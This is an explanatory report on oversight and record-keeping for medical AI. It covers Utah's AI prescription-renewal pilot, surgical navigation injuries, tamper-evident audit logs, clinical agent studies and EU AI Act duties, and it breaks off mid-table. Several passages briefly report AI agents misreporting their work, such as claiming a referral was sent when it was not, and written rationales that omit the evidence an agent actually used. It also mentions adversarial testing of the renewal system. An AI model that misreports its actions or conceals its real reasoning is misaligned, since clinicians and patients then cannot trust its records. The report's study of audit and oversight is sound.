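In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions for drugs such as blood pressure tablets, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A patient can take an unsuitable blood pressure tablet for months before anyone notices, whereas an insulin pump's mistake usually shows up on a glucose sensor within hours. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a video service with doctors. A physician has to approve every renewal at first, but the company can earn the right to drop that approval.

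State and federal laws don't normally let software prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside particular state rules for up to a year so a company can test a product under supervision, if the agency in charge of those rules agrees. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

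### From a pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Despite the title, both sides signed the agreement in October 2025. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

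Patients first prove who they are through an outside identity service and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the photograph and checks that the name matches. It then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a physician.

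Otherwise, the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or refers the patient to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it back to one of Doctronic's physicians through a direct line. This is a real override because the patient doesn't have the tablets yet. However, the pharmacist can act only on the information available at the counter, which may show an interaction with another drug but usually won't show that the patient's kidneys are failing.

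### Removing the physician's approval

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. The last column places each on Liu and Liu's autonomy scale.

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | What physicians review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | A3 |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of referred cases | A3 |

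The system reaches A3 at the start of phase 2, because from then on nobody approves individual renewals before they take effect. Reviewing every case afterwards makes errors easier to find but doesn't change the level. Even in phase 3, the system stays below A4 because it cannot adjust the treatment.

A review done after a prescription goes out protects the patient more if it happens quickly. A physician who finds a mistake the next morning can phone the pharmacy, perhaps before the patient has collected the drug. After a month, the patient may have taken 30 tablets. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce to the state's medical board, says that phase 2 reviews would take place "soon after" a prescription goes out, but the signed agreement sets no deadline.

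Published accounts differ on how the first 250 are counted. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the figure as 250 patients, while Dinsmore gives 250 renewals in each class of drug. Both are correct, but for different versions of the rule. The figure in the signed agreement is for patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately once the company has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The Office must still approve each move to phase 2.

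The new rule is much stricter. Under the old one, easy renewals for allergy tablets could have counted towards ending prior review of blood thinners. If blood thinners made up 3% of requests, physicians would have checked only seven or eight of those prescriptions before prior review ended. The list of drugs has at least nine classes, so if these are the groups the state means, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before prior review ends for every class.

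### What the first results show

Results from the pilot came out in May 2026. The system advised renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, and the reviewers judged 69% of the referrals appropriate. For 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
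|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Refer | 193 | 87 | 280 |

Without prior review, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have gone through even though a physician wanted more information or would have refused. Not all of these renewals would have caused harm, since a physician may ask for a recent blood pressure reading and then renew the drug. The 87 unnecessary referrals take time and may delay treatment, but a person still reviews them.

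*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, calls the system's overcaution "good" and reports that clinicians agreed with it as often as they agreed with each other. The second finding is useful because no system can be expected to match every doctor when doctors differ. But agreement rates don't distinguish harmless disagreements from serious ones. Two doctors may disagree mostly about harmless matters, while the software may miss something both would have caught, so the content of the 65 disagreements is more informative than their number.

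Doctronic analysed the disagreements itself, using a published medical risk scale, and rated the cases it reported from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, also mentions an outside test in which people tried to mislead the system. The testers found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

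The agreement requires the reviewing physicians to hold a licence but not to be independent of Doctronic. They may also be subject to automation bias if they see the system's recommendation before forming their own view. Both factors would tend to raise the rate at which physicians agree with the system, so 91% is more likely to overstate its performance than to understate it. The figure is also subject to chance. With 250 requests, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 94%.

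If physicians in phase 3 reviewed 5–10% of renewals at random and the error rate stayed the same, they would see only three to seven of the 65 disputed renewals. That is enough to estimate the error rate over several months, but about 60 patients per 1,000 requests would still get a renewal that a physician would have questioned.

### How little a clean record proves

After three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Office. The calculation used above for the insulin trials, known as the rule of three, shows how much reassurance such a record can give. If each renewal carries a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance that *n* renewals all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

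(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Renewals without serious harm | Highest compatible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate is probably far below 1 in 83, because most people who renew a long-standing prescription come to no harm whoever approves it, but 250 uneventful renewals are too few to show this. Even a clean record through phases 1 and 2 could not rule out a rate of 0.24%, which would mean 240 patients seriously harmed each year if the system went on to handle 100,000 renewals a year.

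The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the harm and connect it with the renewal. A stomach haemorrhage from a blood thinner may be noticed quickly, but slow kidney damage may not. In phase 1, physicians stop the renewals they consider unsafe, so the absence of harm shows only that the software and the physicians are safe together. Evidence about the software alone has to come from the decisions physicians rejected, or from phase 2, when patients are already exposed to its mistakes.

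### Missed medicine and missing records

The argument for the pilot is that running out of medicine also harms patients. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, company co-founder Matt Pavelle said that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. The service works at night and in several languages, and a patient who has just moved doesn't need to wait weeks for a new doctor.

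The national figure is a poor guide to what this service can achieve. People also stop taking drugs because of side effects or cost, or because they forget, and a quick renewal helps with none of these. The Office acknowledged on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, since it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. To show a benefit, the state would need to compare how regularly similar patients take their medicine with and without the service.

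Critics pointed out that Doctronic could renew prescriptions without a patient's full health record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed metformin, a diabetes drug, but not that a blood test last month showed failing kidneys. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) and considered whether to require access to the full record.

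The Office argued that ordinary care often doesn't meet that standard either. Doctors covering for a colleague approve queues of renewals with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists may give emergency refills based on the pharmacy's own records. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

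The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past records also matter most in long-term illness, because the question is often whether something has changed since the last prescription. The Office nevertheless recommended a softer rule, under which Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline.

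One of its reasons was that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the end of the same memorandum, where the Office proposed new conditions for several drugs still on the list:

- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system should ask about bleeding before each renewal and refer anyone who reports it. Current laboratory results should be on file, and the patient should see a physician at about day 90.
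- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, a blood test should be on file within 30 days of the first renewal.
- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, should come off the list altogether.

The Office evidently thought that a conversation and a dispensing record were not enough, at least for these drugs. Targeted requirements like these are a sensible compromise, since someone renewing an allergy spray hardly needs a complete record. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital.

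### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision in which a doctor checks for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this check may stay on a poor treatment for years.

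The state refused the next day, replying that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that physicians were reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the concern about patients in phase 1, but the board's letter was about a system designed to work without it. The officials invited the board to examine the pilot's data, and the board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the Office.

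In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board in more detail. It accepted that AI could help with routine administration, but argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to run on its own. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. The College wanted tests of whether the software misses important problems, wrongly refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

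Another objection is that AI renewals reduce visits to the doctor. According to the article in *JAMA Health Forum*, doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. The agreement limits the number of renewals without an appointment, so patients still make some of these visits, but less often.

Responsibility for mistakes was also unclear. The Office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts have not yet settled who is liable in such cases (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

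State officials stress that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but from phase 2 onwards that physician may not have reviewed the case by the time the drug is dispensed. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal they left to the AI, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue.

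### New pilots and outside evaluators

In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because software from Nolla Health diagnoses the patient and chooses the first prescription. Patients scan their faces with a phone and answer questions. The system may prescribe only creams and similar skin treatments, and must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

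The state had already authorised another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The newer agreements set numerical conditions for reducing review, whereas Doctronic's lists how often the AI agrees with physicians as a measure but sets no minimum.

| Company | Review before release | Review of every case afterwards | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | No figure in the signed agreement |
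| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients, by two physicians | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | 95%, and no serious adverse events |

The figures for Legion come from the Utah Department of Commerce, and those for Nolla from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have failed both tests, assuming the companies count agreement the same way. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. Such a strict threshold protects patients, but it also gives reviewers who work for the company a reason to pass doubtful cases, so the reviewers need to be independent. By the rule of three, finding no serious harm among Nolla's first 100 patients would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, though a rate that high is very unlikely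 for skin creams.

The state has also learned from the dispute over Doctronic's terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its system. After a severe adverse event, the acne and pelvic floor pilots must return at once to physician review of every case. This fallback is good in principle, but a company that had been reviewing a tenth of its prescriptions would need ten times as much physician time for review.

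Independent review of Doctronic's system came late. In March the *JAMA Health Forum* article noted that none was planned. Officials later told the medical board that they had initiated one. In October the state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots, as Suzanne Stevens reported for a local television station in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). Auditing firms and academic health organisations are to check de-identified decision logs and test whether the safeguards work. The evaluators will be most useful if they also judge a sample of cases without seeing what the AI or the company's physicians decided.

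Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026, and the pilot can continue only if the Office grants an extension. The state is drafting permanent rules and on 24 November published a proposal for the 2027 legislative session, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the proposal, an "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, a "directive" system acts before review under an approved written protocol, and an "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

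The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By this definition, neither phase 2 nor phase 3 of Doctronic's pilot includes meaningful review, no matter how many cases physicians review later. The draft would also hold the company liable as a health care provider, with no protection from malpractice claims.

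### What patients can contest

Patients' comfort with AI in their care depends on whether a clinician oversees it, according to Gallup's findings from November 2026. Patients in Utah therefore have reason to ask which phase their renewal falls into. Doctronic must tell them that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where to complain. The agreement's required disclosures do not include whether a physician will check the renewal before it goes out, but one more sentence on the screen would tell patients this.

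A stricter demand is that no autonomous output should be final and unreviewable. The pilot largely meets it for patients flagged as unsuitable for renewal, because their cases go to a physician. It falls short at the first step. If the software can't match a patient to the photograph of their pill bottle, they get a message that it can't help and an email address for technical support. A patient who is about to run out of heart tablets needs a doctor or pharmacist more than technical support.

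Wrong approvals are harder to contest, because a patient who gets the drug they asked for has no reason to appeal. Another doctor is most likely to discover the mistake, perhaps weeks later, when reading a blood test and wondering why the patient is still taking the drug. That doctor would need to see what the patient told the chatbot and be able to cancel the remaining supply. Yet the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient.

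## Reconstructing a decision after something goes wrong

Missing records can also make a surgical injury hard to explain. In sinus surgery, a navigation system shows surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which had been on sale for about three years. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

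According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these reports allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

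Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries. The company has an interest in this view, but the reports can't prove the connection. They rose from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year. As with the insulin pumps, the reports don't show how often people used the system, so the rate per operation may not have changed. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that it removes trade secrets from them, and that several may describe the same incident. Lawsuits and news coverage can also prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored.

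Even a real rise in injuries after 2021 would not show that machine learning caused them. An FDA recall notice describes a fault that occurred when surgeons used one version of the TruDi software with two models of curette, a scraping instrument. The screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place, which could lead to a leak of the fluid around the brain or damage to the base of the skull. The notice attributes the fault to software but does not mention AI. To tell whether this fault, the AI or the surgeon caused a particular injury, an investigator would need to know the software version, the instrument, whether the AI function was on, and what the screen displayed.

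None of this is public for the two patients who had strokes. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A court order keeps those records confidential. From the lawyer's description, they show what the surgeon believed, which may differ from what was on the screen.

Better data can change the conclusion about what went wrong. Reuters found 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It said some of the others involved problems with displaying data, but it declined to explain fully what happened in each, so outsiders can't verify its conclusion.

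### What a record must hold

An invented case shows what a hospital would need to record. A 71-year-old woman comes to the emergency department after a fall. Software checks her head scan for bleeding and raises no alarm, and a doctor sends her home. She returns the next morning, confused, with a large bleed.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data as the software received them | Scan in 5 mm slices, received at 21:48. The 1 mm slices arrived at 21:55. | What could the software have detected? |
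| Model and software version | Version 4.2, installed on 3 March | Which other patients did this version assess? |
| Settings | Alarm threshold of 0.50, raised from 0.30 on 12 March | Would the alarm have sounded before the change? |
| Output and stated uncertainty | Probability of bleeding 0.34, at 21:50 | Did the model see nothing, or did it have some suspicion? |
| What the user was shown | "No bleeding detected", without the probability | What did the doctor know about the result? |
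| User's action and reason | Scan open for 40 seconds. Discharge at 22:15: "scan clear, patient alert". | Did the doctor check the scan independently? |
| Outcome | Return at 09:30 with a large bleed. A radiologist finds a thin one on the first scan. | Was the first result wrong? |

If the hospital had only the doctor's note, it would probably conclude that the doctor had been careless or that the model couldn't detect the bleed. The full record suggests that the threshold was the problem. Because the hospital kept the scan and the software version, an engineer can also rerun the model. With the 1 mm slices, it gives a probability of 0.71. The alarm would therefore have sounded if the hospital had kept the old threshold or if the software had waited five minutes for the better images.

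The hospital can also search the log for every scan since 12 March with a probability between 0.30 and 0.50, and ask a radiologist to look at those scans again. This might find another missed bleed before the patient gets worse.

The log shows that the scan was open for 40 seconds, but not whether the doctor looked at it carefully. The higher threshold may have been a reasonable response to too many false alarms, so the hospital also needs a record of who changed it and why. Canada's outbreak service lacked such a record when its Alerts stopped. The outcome is the easiest field to lose, because the woman might have gone to a different hospital the next morning. Somebody also has to read the log. In a similar example from Gaube and colleagues, software records diagnoses made from head scans and a senior radiologist audits them.

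In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 16 Kenyan clinics where staff could send their notes to GPT-4o for advice. The clinics stored the notes the model received, its advice and the final notes, so reviewers could check whether the advice had reached the final notes. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 of these, at least part of the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by it.

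The reviewers could compare the advice with what clinicians had written before and after it, but they could not tell why a clinician had changed a note. The clinician might have already planned a treatment but not yet typed it in. A later audit of the most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's first note. Without that note, a reviewer could easily have blamed the model for the clinician's idea. A brief reason from the clinician for each change would have resolved some of the remaining doubt.

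### How a log reveals tampering

After an injury, the people who keep the log may have a motive to change it. An append-only log reduces this risk by letting software add entries but not edit or delete them. Anyone who finds a mistake adds a correction, and the original stays in place. An administrator with full access to the computer may still be able to alter an old entry, so some logs also use a hash chain.

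A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. The chain works as follows:

1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry and calculates a new hash from that entry and the first hash together.
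3. It continues in this way, so that each hash depends on every earlier entry.
4. To check the log, an auditor repeats all the calculations and compares the results with the stored hashes.

New hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

A simplified version of H shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The entries are the probabilities of bleeding, in percent, for three scans, and the chain starts from zero. Later, someone changes the first entry from 34 to 4 to blame the model for the missed bleed.

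| Scan | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 71 | 18 | 71 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 41 | 12 | 26 |

The second and third entries are the same as before, but their hashes have changed. An auditor who knows the last hash used to be 41 can tell that someone altered the log.

This works only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the old hash. A person who controls the whole system could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last few entries. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) therefore require hospitals to send the latest hash regularly to an outside witness. Their design also calls for storage that can't be overwritten and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. They see no need for a blockchain within one hospital, though institutions with no common administrator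 might reasonably share control of the log. In their test, verifying 100,000 entries took about two thirds of a second.

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed a log entry since the software wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. At Tyler, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine displayed a small dose while giving a massive one, and a hash chain would have preserved the wrong figure. It would also preserve a doctor's false claim to have examined a scan. Investigators have to compare the log with independent evidence, such as the patient's injuries or readings from a second sensor.

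A hash chain cannot prove that a log is complete. If the software crashes before it writes an entry, the chain continues from the previous entry without a break. A hospital can look for gaps by comparing the log with a separate count. If the scanner took 412 head scans in a month and the log has 409 entries, three are missing.

### Why a model's written reasoning is not enough

Records get more complicated when a language model works as an agent, choosing tests and treatments over many steps. Most such agents write out their reasoning as they go, but *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a written rationale may omit the evidence on which the agent acted. A hospital that treats the rationale as the explanation of what happened may therefore miss that evidence.

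A hospital should keep the model's written explanation if a doctor saw it, because it may have persuaded the doctor. But to find out what influenced the model, investigators need to remove or change a piece of evidence and see whether the decision changes. Bao and colleagues built an agent, Decision2Care, that makes this easy.

At each step in Decision2Care, a decision model receives the patient's information and a fixed list of options, such as the available tests. It returns a probability for each option rather than a written decision. A separate program then applies simple rules. For example, it orders a particular blood test if the model gives at least a 50% probability that the test should be done now. The log contains every question, the information available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule that the program applied.

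One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the model gave a blood clot in the lungs a probability of only 0.05 and an inflamed gallbladder 0.89, although the gallbladder was gone. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can see the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

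Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, in a median of 2.2 seconds. A conventional agent that writes out its reasoning took more than 90 seconds and diagnosed between 86.1% and 91.7% correctly, depending on its language model. A hospital that chose Decision2Care over the best of these would get a clearer record but about five more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. The gap in accuracy may narrow, because more than half of it came from cases of inflamed gallbladder, and Decision2Care did better on these with a different decision model.

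The researchers also removed evidence and repeated the diagnosis. Among 37 patients with pancreatitis, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points when they removed the results for two pancreatic enzymes, but didn't change when they removed any other source. This is direct evidence of what the model relied on, which a written explanation of its reasoning can't provide.

Decision2Care can also set aside low-confidence cases. At a threshold of 0.70, it kept 269 of the 546 diagnoses and would have sent the rest to a clinician. Of the 269, 265 were correct. In each of the four errors, its confidence had jumped after one imaging report, and in three of them it reached the right diagnosis when that report was removed. In the fourth, an ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent had never ordered the enzyme test that would have pointed to pancreatitis.

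A logged probability of 0.96 shows that the model rated one option far above the others, but not why, and the researchers have not tested whether diagnoses with that probability are right 96% of the time. The fixed list stops the agent from inventing tests, but the agent also can't choose a useful test that somebody left off the list. All the results come from past records, so nobody knows yet whether doctors would use the log well or whether patients would benefit.

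### Right diagnoses with unsafe steps

A hospital that reviews only wrong diagnoses will miss some dangerous decisions. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed ClinTraj, a method for auditing every decision on the way to a diagnosis. They used 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, 96 from an American one, and 108 written teaching cases. Seven AI systems worked through the Chinese cases, and four of the seven also worked through the rest.

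The researchers replayed each case in stages. At each stage, the AI system received only the information clinicians could have had by then, and recommended tests, treatments and whether to send the patient home. A language model rated every decision for clinical validity and, separately, for potential harm, since a clinically sensible treatment may still be risky. Three people with clinical backgrounds then rated each decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. The final results are based on these human ratings.

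In the Chinese cases, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm (confidence interval 43% to 67%). The share was 76% in the American hospital's cases and 40% in the teaching cases. The most common failure was omitting something urgent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. A reviewer who had only a log of the final diagnoses would count all of those runs as successes.

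Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when somebody corrects the AI. They stopped 150 runs at the first serious error in each, then had the system continue from that point with different kinds of feedback. In one version, it received only a notice that its decision had been rejected and an instruction to reconsider. In another, it received a structured correction with the problem, the right action and the reason.

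| Result | Rejection only | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error gone, and next decision defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The structured correction was clearly better at repairing the error, and the same content in ordinary prose worked about as well. But new problems were also more common after the structured correction, by 10.5 percentage points, though this difference is uncertain (confidence interval 2 to 19 points). One likely reason is that the systems kept following the correction after new test results had made it out of date. A doctor who overrides an agent should therefore say what was wrong, and someone should check the agent's next few decisions as carefully as the one that failed. The log should also include the correction, or a later reviewer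 won't know why the agent changed course.

The harm figures depend heavily on who does the rating. The language model judged 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, while clinicians judged 23.5% to be so. When ten clinicians rated the same 50 errors for moderate or severe harm, they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The raters were told to judge only on the evidence available at the time, but they also knew each patient's final diagnosis, which can make an early mistake look more obvious than it was. Because this was a replay, no patient received the recommended care. The results therefore measure possible harm, and a doctor might have stopped some of these decisions.

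### Checking an action before it happens

ClinGuard, the system whose log uses a hash chain, is meant to prevent some of the mistakes that an audit would find only afterwards. Developers at Duke University designed it for administrative work around patient care, such as finding a place in a nursing facility for someone leaving hospital. When a language model proposes an action, ClinGuard checks it against written rules, then approves it, returns it for revision, or blocks it and refers it to a person.

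ClinGuard makes a record for every proposal, including those it stops. Besides the information in the head scan example, the record lists the alternatives the agent considered and rejected, the rules that applied and their versions, and whether the approved action was completed. An agent can write that it has sent a referral when the referral never left the hospital, so a record of only what the agent wrote would be misleading.

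Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard's checks by inserting faults into proposals, such as an invented policy number or a task falsely marked as complete. ClinGuard caught 91% of 1,000 faults in proposals for simulated patients and 87% of 500 faults in proposals based on real, de-identified records. The checks and the log took less than 1% of total processing time.

These figures are limited evidence of ClinGuard's reliability. The researchers derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so the test shows that the rules work as written but provides little evidence about mistakes nobody anticipated. More importantly, ClinGuard approved no proposals in the test, partly because the patient records lacked required forms. Blocking every proposal guaranteed that it would block the faulty ones, and the test can't show how often it would hold up a good referral.

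ClinGuard has not yet run in live care, and the connection that would let it change commercial patient records exists only as a specification. Its developers, three of whom are named inventors on a patent application for the method, plan a trial at Duke in which wards will switch to the system in random order. Decision2Care and ClinTraj also lack prospective trials, which would follow patients from the start while clinicians use the systems. Such trials are feasible, since *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one that randomised groups rather than individual patients.

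If ClinGuard can't write to its log, it authorises nothing. This prevents unrecorded actions, but a fault in the log can then stop transfers, so the hospital needs staff who can arrange them by hand. The same rule would be a bad idea for an insulin pump, where it is usually safer to continue treatment and record the gap.

### The costs of keeping records

Storage is the smallest problem for most systems. If a text record takes 20 kilobytes and a hospital makes 5,000 automated decisions a day, the log grows by about 37 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. Scans are much larger, but the log can link to the hospital's image archive as long as the archive keeps the exact images the software used. Keeping the old model may be harder. If a company retires a model that runs on its own servers, the hospital can no longer repeat the decision, even with a perfect copy of the input.

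A detailed log also contains a lot of private information. Chen and colleagues removed names, places and dates from the hospital records before any model processed them, but they still won't release the case texts because an unusual illness can identify a patient. Data protection can also limit the audit. The access rules for the American records excluded systems that run on outside companies' servers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, although hospitals may be especially likely to buy these.

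An append-only log can also conflict with a duty to delete a patient's data. A hospital can avoid this by storing the data separately and putting only their hash in the log. It can then delete the data without breaking the log's hash chain, but it can no longer reconstruct the decision that used them. It therefore has to decide in advance how long an investigation might need the data.

Software can fill in most of the fields, so clinicians mainly need time to give reasons and review cases. Reviewing takes a lot of work. The ClinTraj team needed 4,116 ratings to assess 300 runs, and in the Kenyan study, 30 physicians were trained to review fewer than 1,500 consultations. Every ClinGuard rule must also have an owner who updates or removes it. A hospital can't examine every decision this closely, but it can review all cases of serious injury and a random sample of other cases.

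Fear of being sued may damage the quality of the record more than anything else. If a doctor writes "followed the software, no time to check", the hospital can learn from the note, but a patient's lawyer can also use it as evidence. Next time, the doctor may write "clinically appropriate", which is safer for the doctor but tells the hospital nothing useful. European law will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but it cannot make doctors explain their decisions candidly.

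Hospitals can reduce this problem by separating the facts from the discussion. Software should automatically record the inputs, outputs, screen and times, and an injured patient should be able to obtain this record. Doctors can discuss their reasons at a morbidity and mortality conference, a meeting where clinicians review a case that went wrong, preferably where the law protects what they say. The drawback is that patients may not learn everything the doctor was thinking. The automatic record can also help the doctor. In the head scan example, it shows that the screen displayed "No bleeding detected" but not the probability of 0.34.

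## What European and American rules require

Unless the law specifies otherwise, the company that sells a hospital alarm decides what the alarm's log records, and the hospital decides who may read it. The European Union has passed a law that regulates some of this, but its main requirements will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The United States has required transparency about some predictive software in patients' records since January 2025, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

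### The duties in the EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks this year's amendments in the text. Five articles deal most directly with tracing, questioning and stopping a decision.

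| Article | What it requires in plain words | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system automatically records events throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. | Provider |
| 13, information | Instructions give the deployer the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. | Provider |
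| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer |
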